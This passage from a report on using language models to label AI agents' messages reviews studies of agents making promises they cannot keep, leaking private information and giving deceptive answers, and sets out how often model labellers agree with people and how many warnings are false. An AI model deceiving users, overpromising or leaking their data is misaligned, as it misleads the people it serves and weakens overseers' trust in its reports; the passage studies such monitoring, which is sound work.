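The instructions also have to define the label narrowly. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise their users things they can't do, such as sending an email without an email tool. It treats an email drafted for the user as containing no commitment by the agent. That definition suits the study, but a labeller using it would miss the annual plan, where the commitment would be the company's. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) asks more specific questions, such as whether a message tells the person who received a promise that the agent will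 drop it and why. A plain report that the agent has done what it promised doesn't count. Questions like this leave the model less room for interpretation than "Is this message honest?"

### How accurate the labels are

Models agree with people most often when the question is specific and the answer is in the text. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle private information, a model judged whether agents had leaked each of 157 protected items and matched human annotators on 95.5% of them. The paper attributes this largely to defining clearly what was private and requiring the model to cite the leaked content. In *CI-Work* (2026), a similar benchmark for office work, agreement was 88%. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the model missed a use of sensitive information that people had caught, so someone who read only the messages it flagged would have missed it too.

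Agreement is generally lower when the label describes what a speaker is doing. *Latent-IM* (2026) had a model classify conversational moves in speech. The model matched the most common human answer for 73.9% of items, and for 90.5% of those where all three annotators had agreed. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tested labels for persuasion strategies, which are closer to the question of pressure. In text written by language models, the classifier found 69 of 71 strategies but reported another 37 that weren't there. The person checking it started from the classifier's own labels, which may have made it look more accurate than it was.

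The rarer deceptive messages are, the larger the share of warnings that are false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared a model's labels for deceptive answers with the majority view of human annotators. The model caught 88.9% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the honest ones. Of the answers it flagged, 94.4% were deceptive, but these figures imply that about two-thirds of the sample was deceptive. If only 10 of an agent's 1,000 emails were deceptive, a model with the same error rates would flag about 9 of them and 113 honest emails, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

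In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers checked their model's labels for suicidal and violent thoughts by reading every message that had received one. They upheld 69 of 81 labels for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Such a review corrects false alarms, but it can't find messages that the model failed to flag.

All these figures measure agreement with people, who also disagree with each other. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled 600 sets of model output for deception, including deception by leaving out important risks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.554 for answers about education, though above 0.8 in most other subjects. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that annotators of privacy decisions disagreed especially about omissions. Giving a model several people's judgements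 of the same case brought its labels closer to the researchers' but did not remove the disagreement.

In the constructed session, a label would save the developer almost no time, because the only message is a six-word email. Labels could help more when an agent sends hundreds of messages a day. A program could use them to suggest which messages to read first, while still listing them all.
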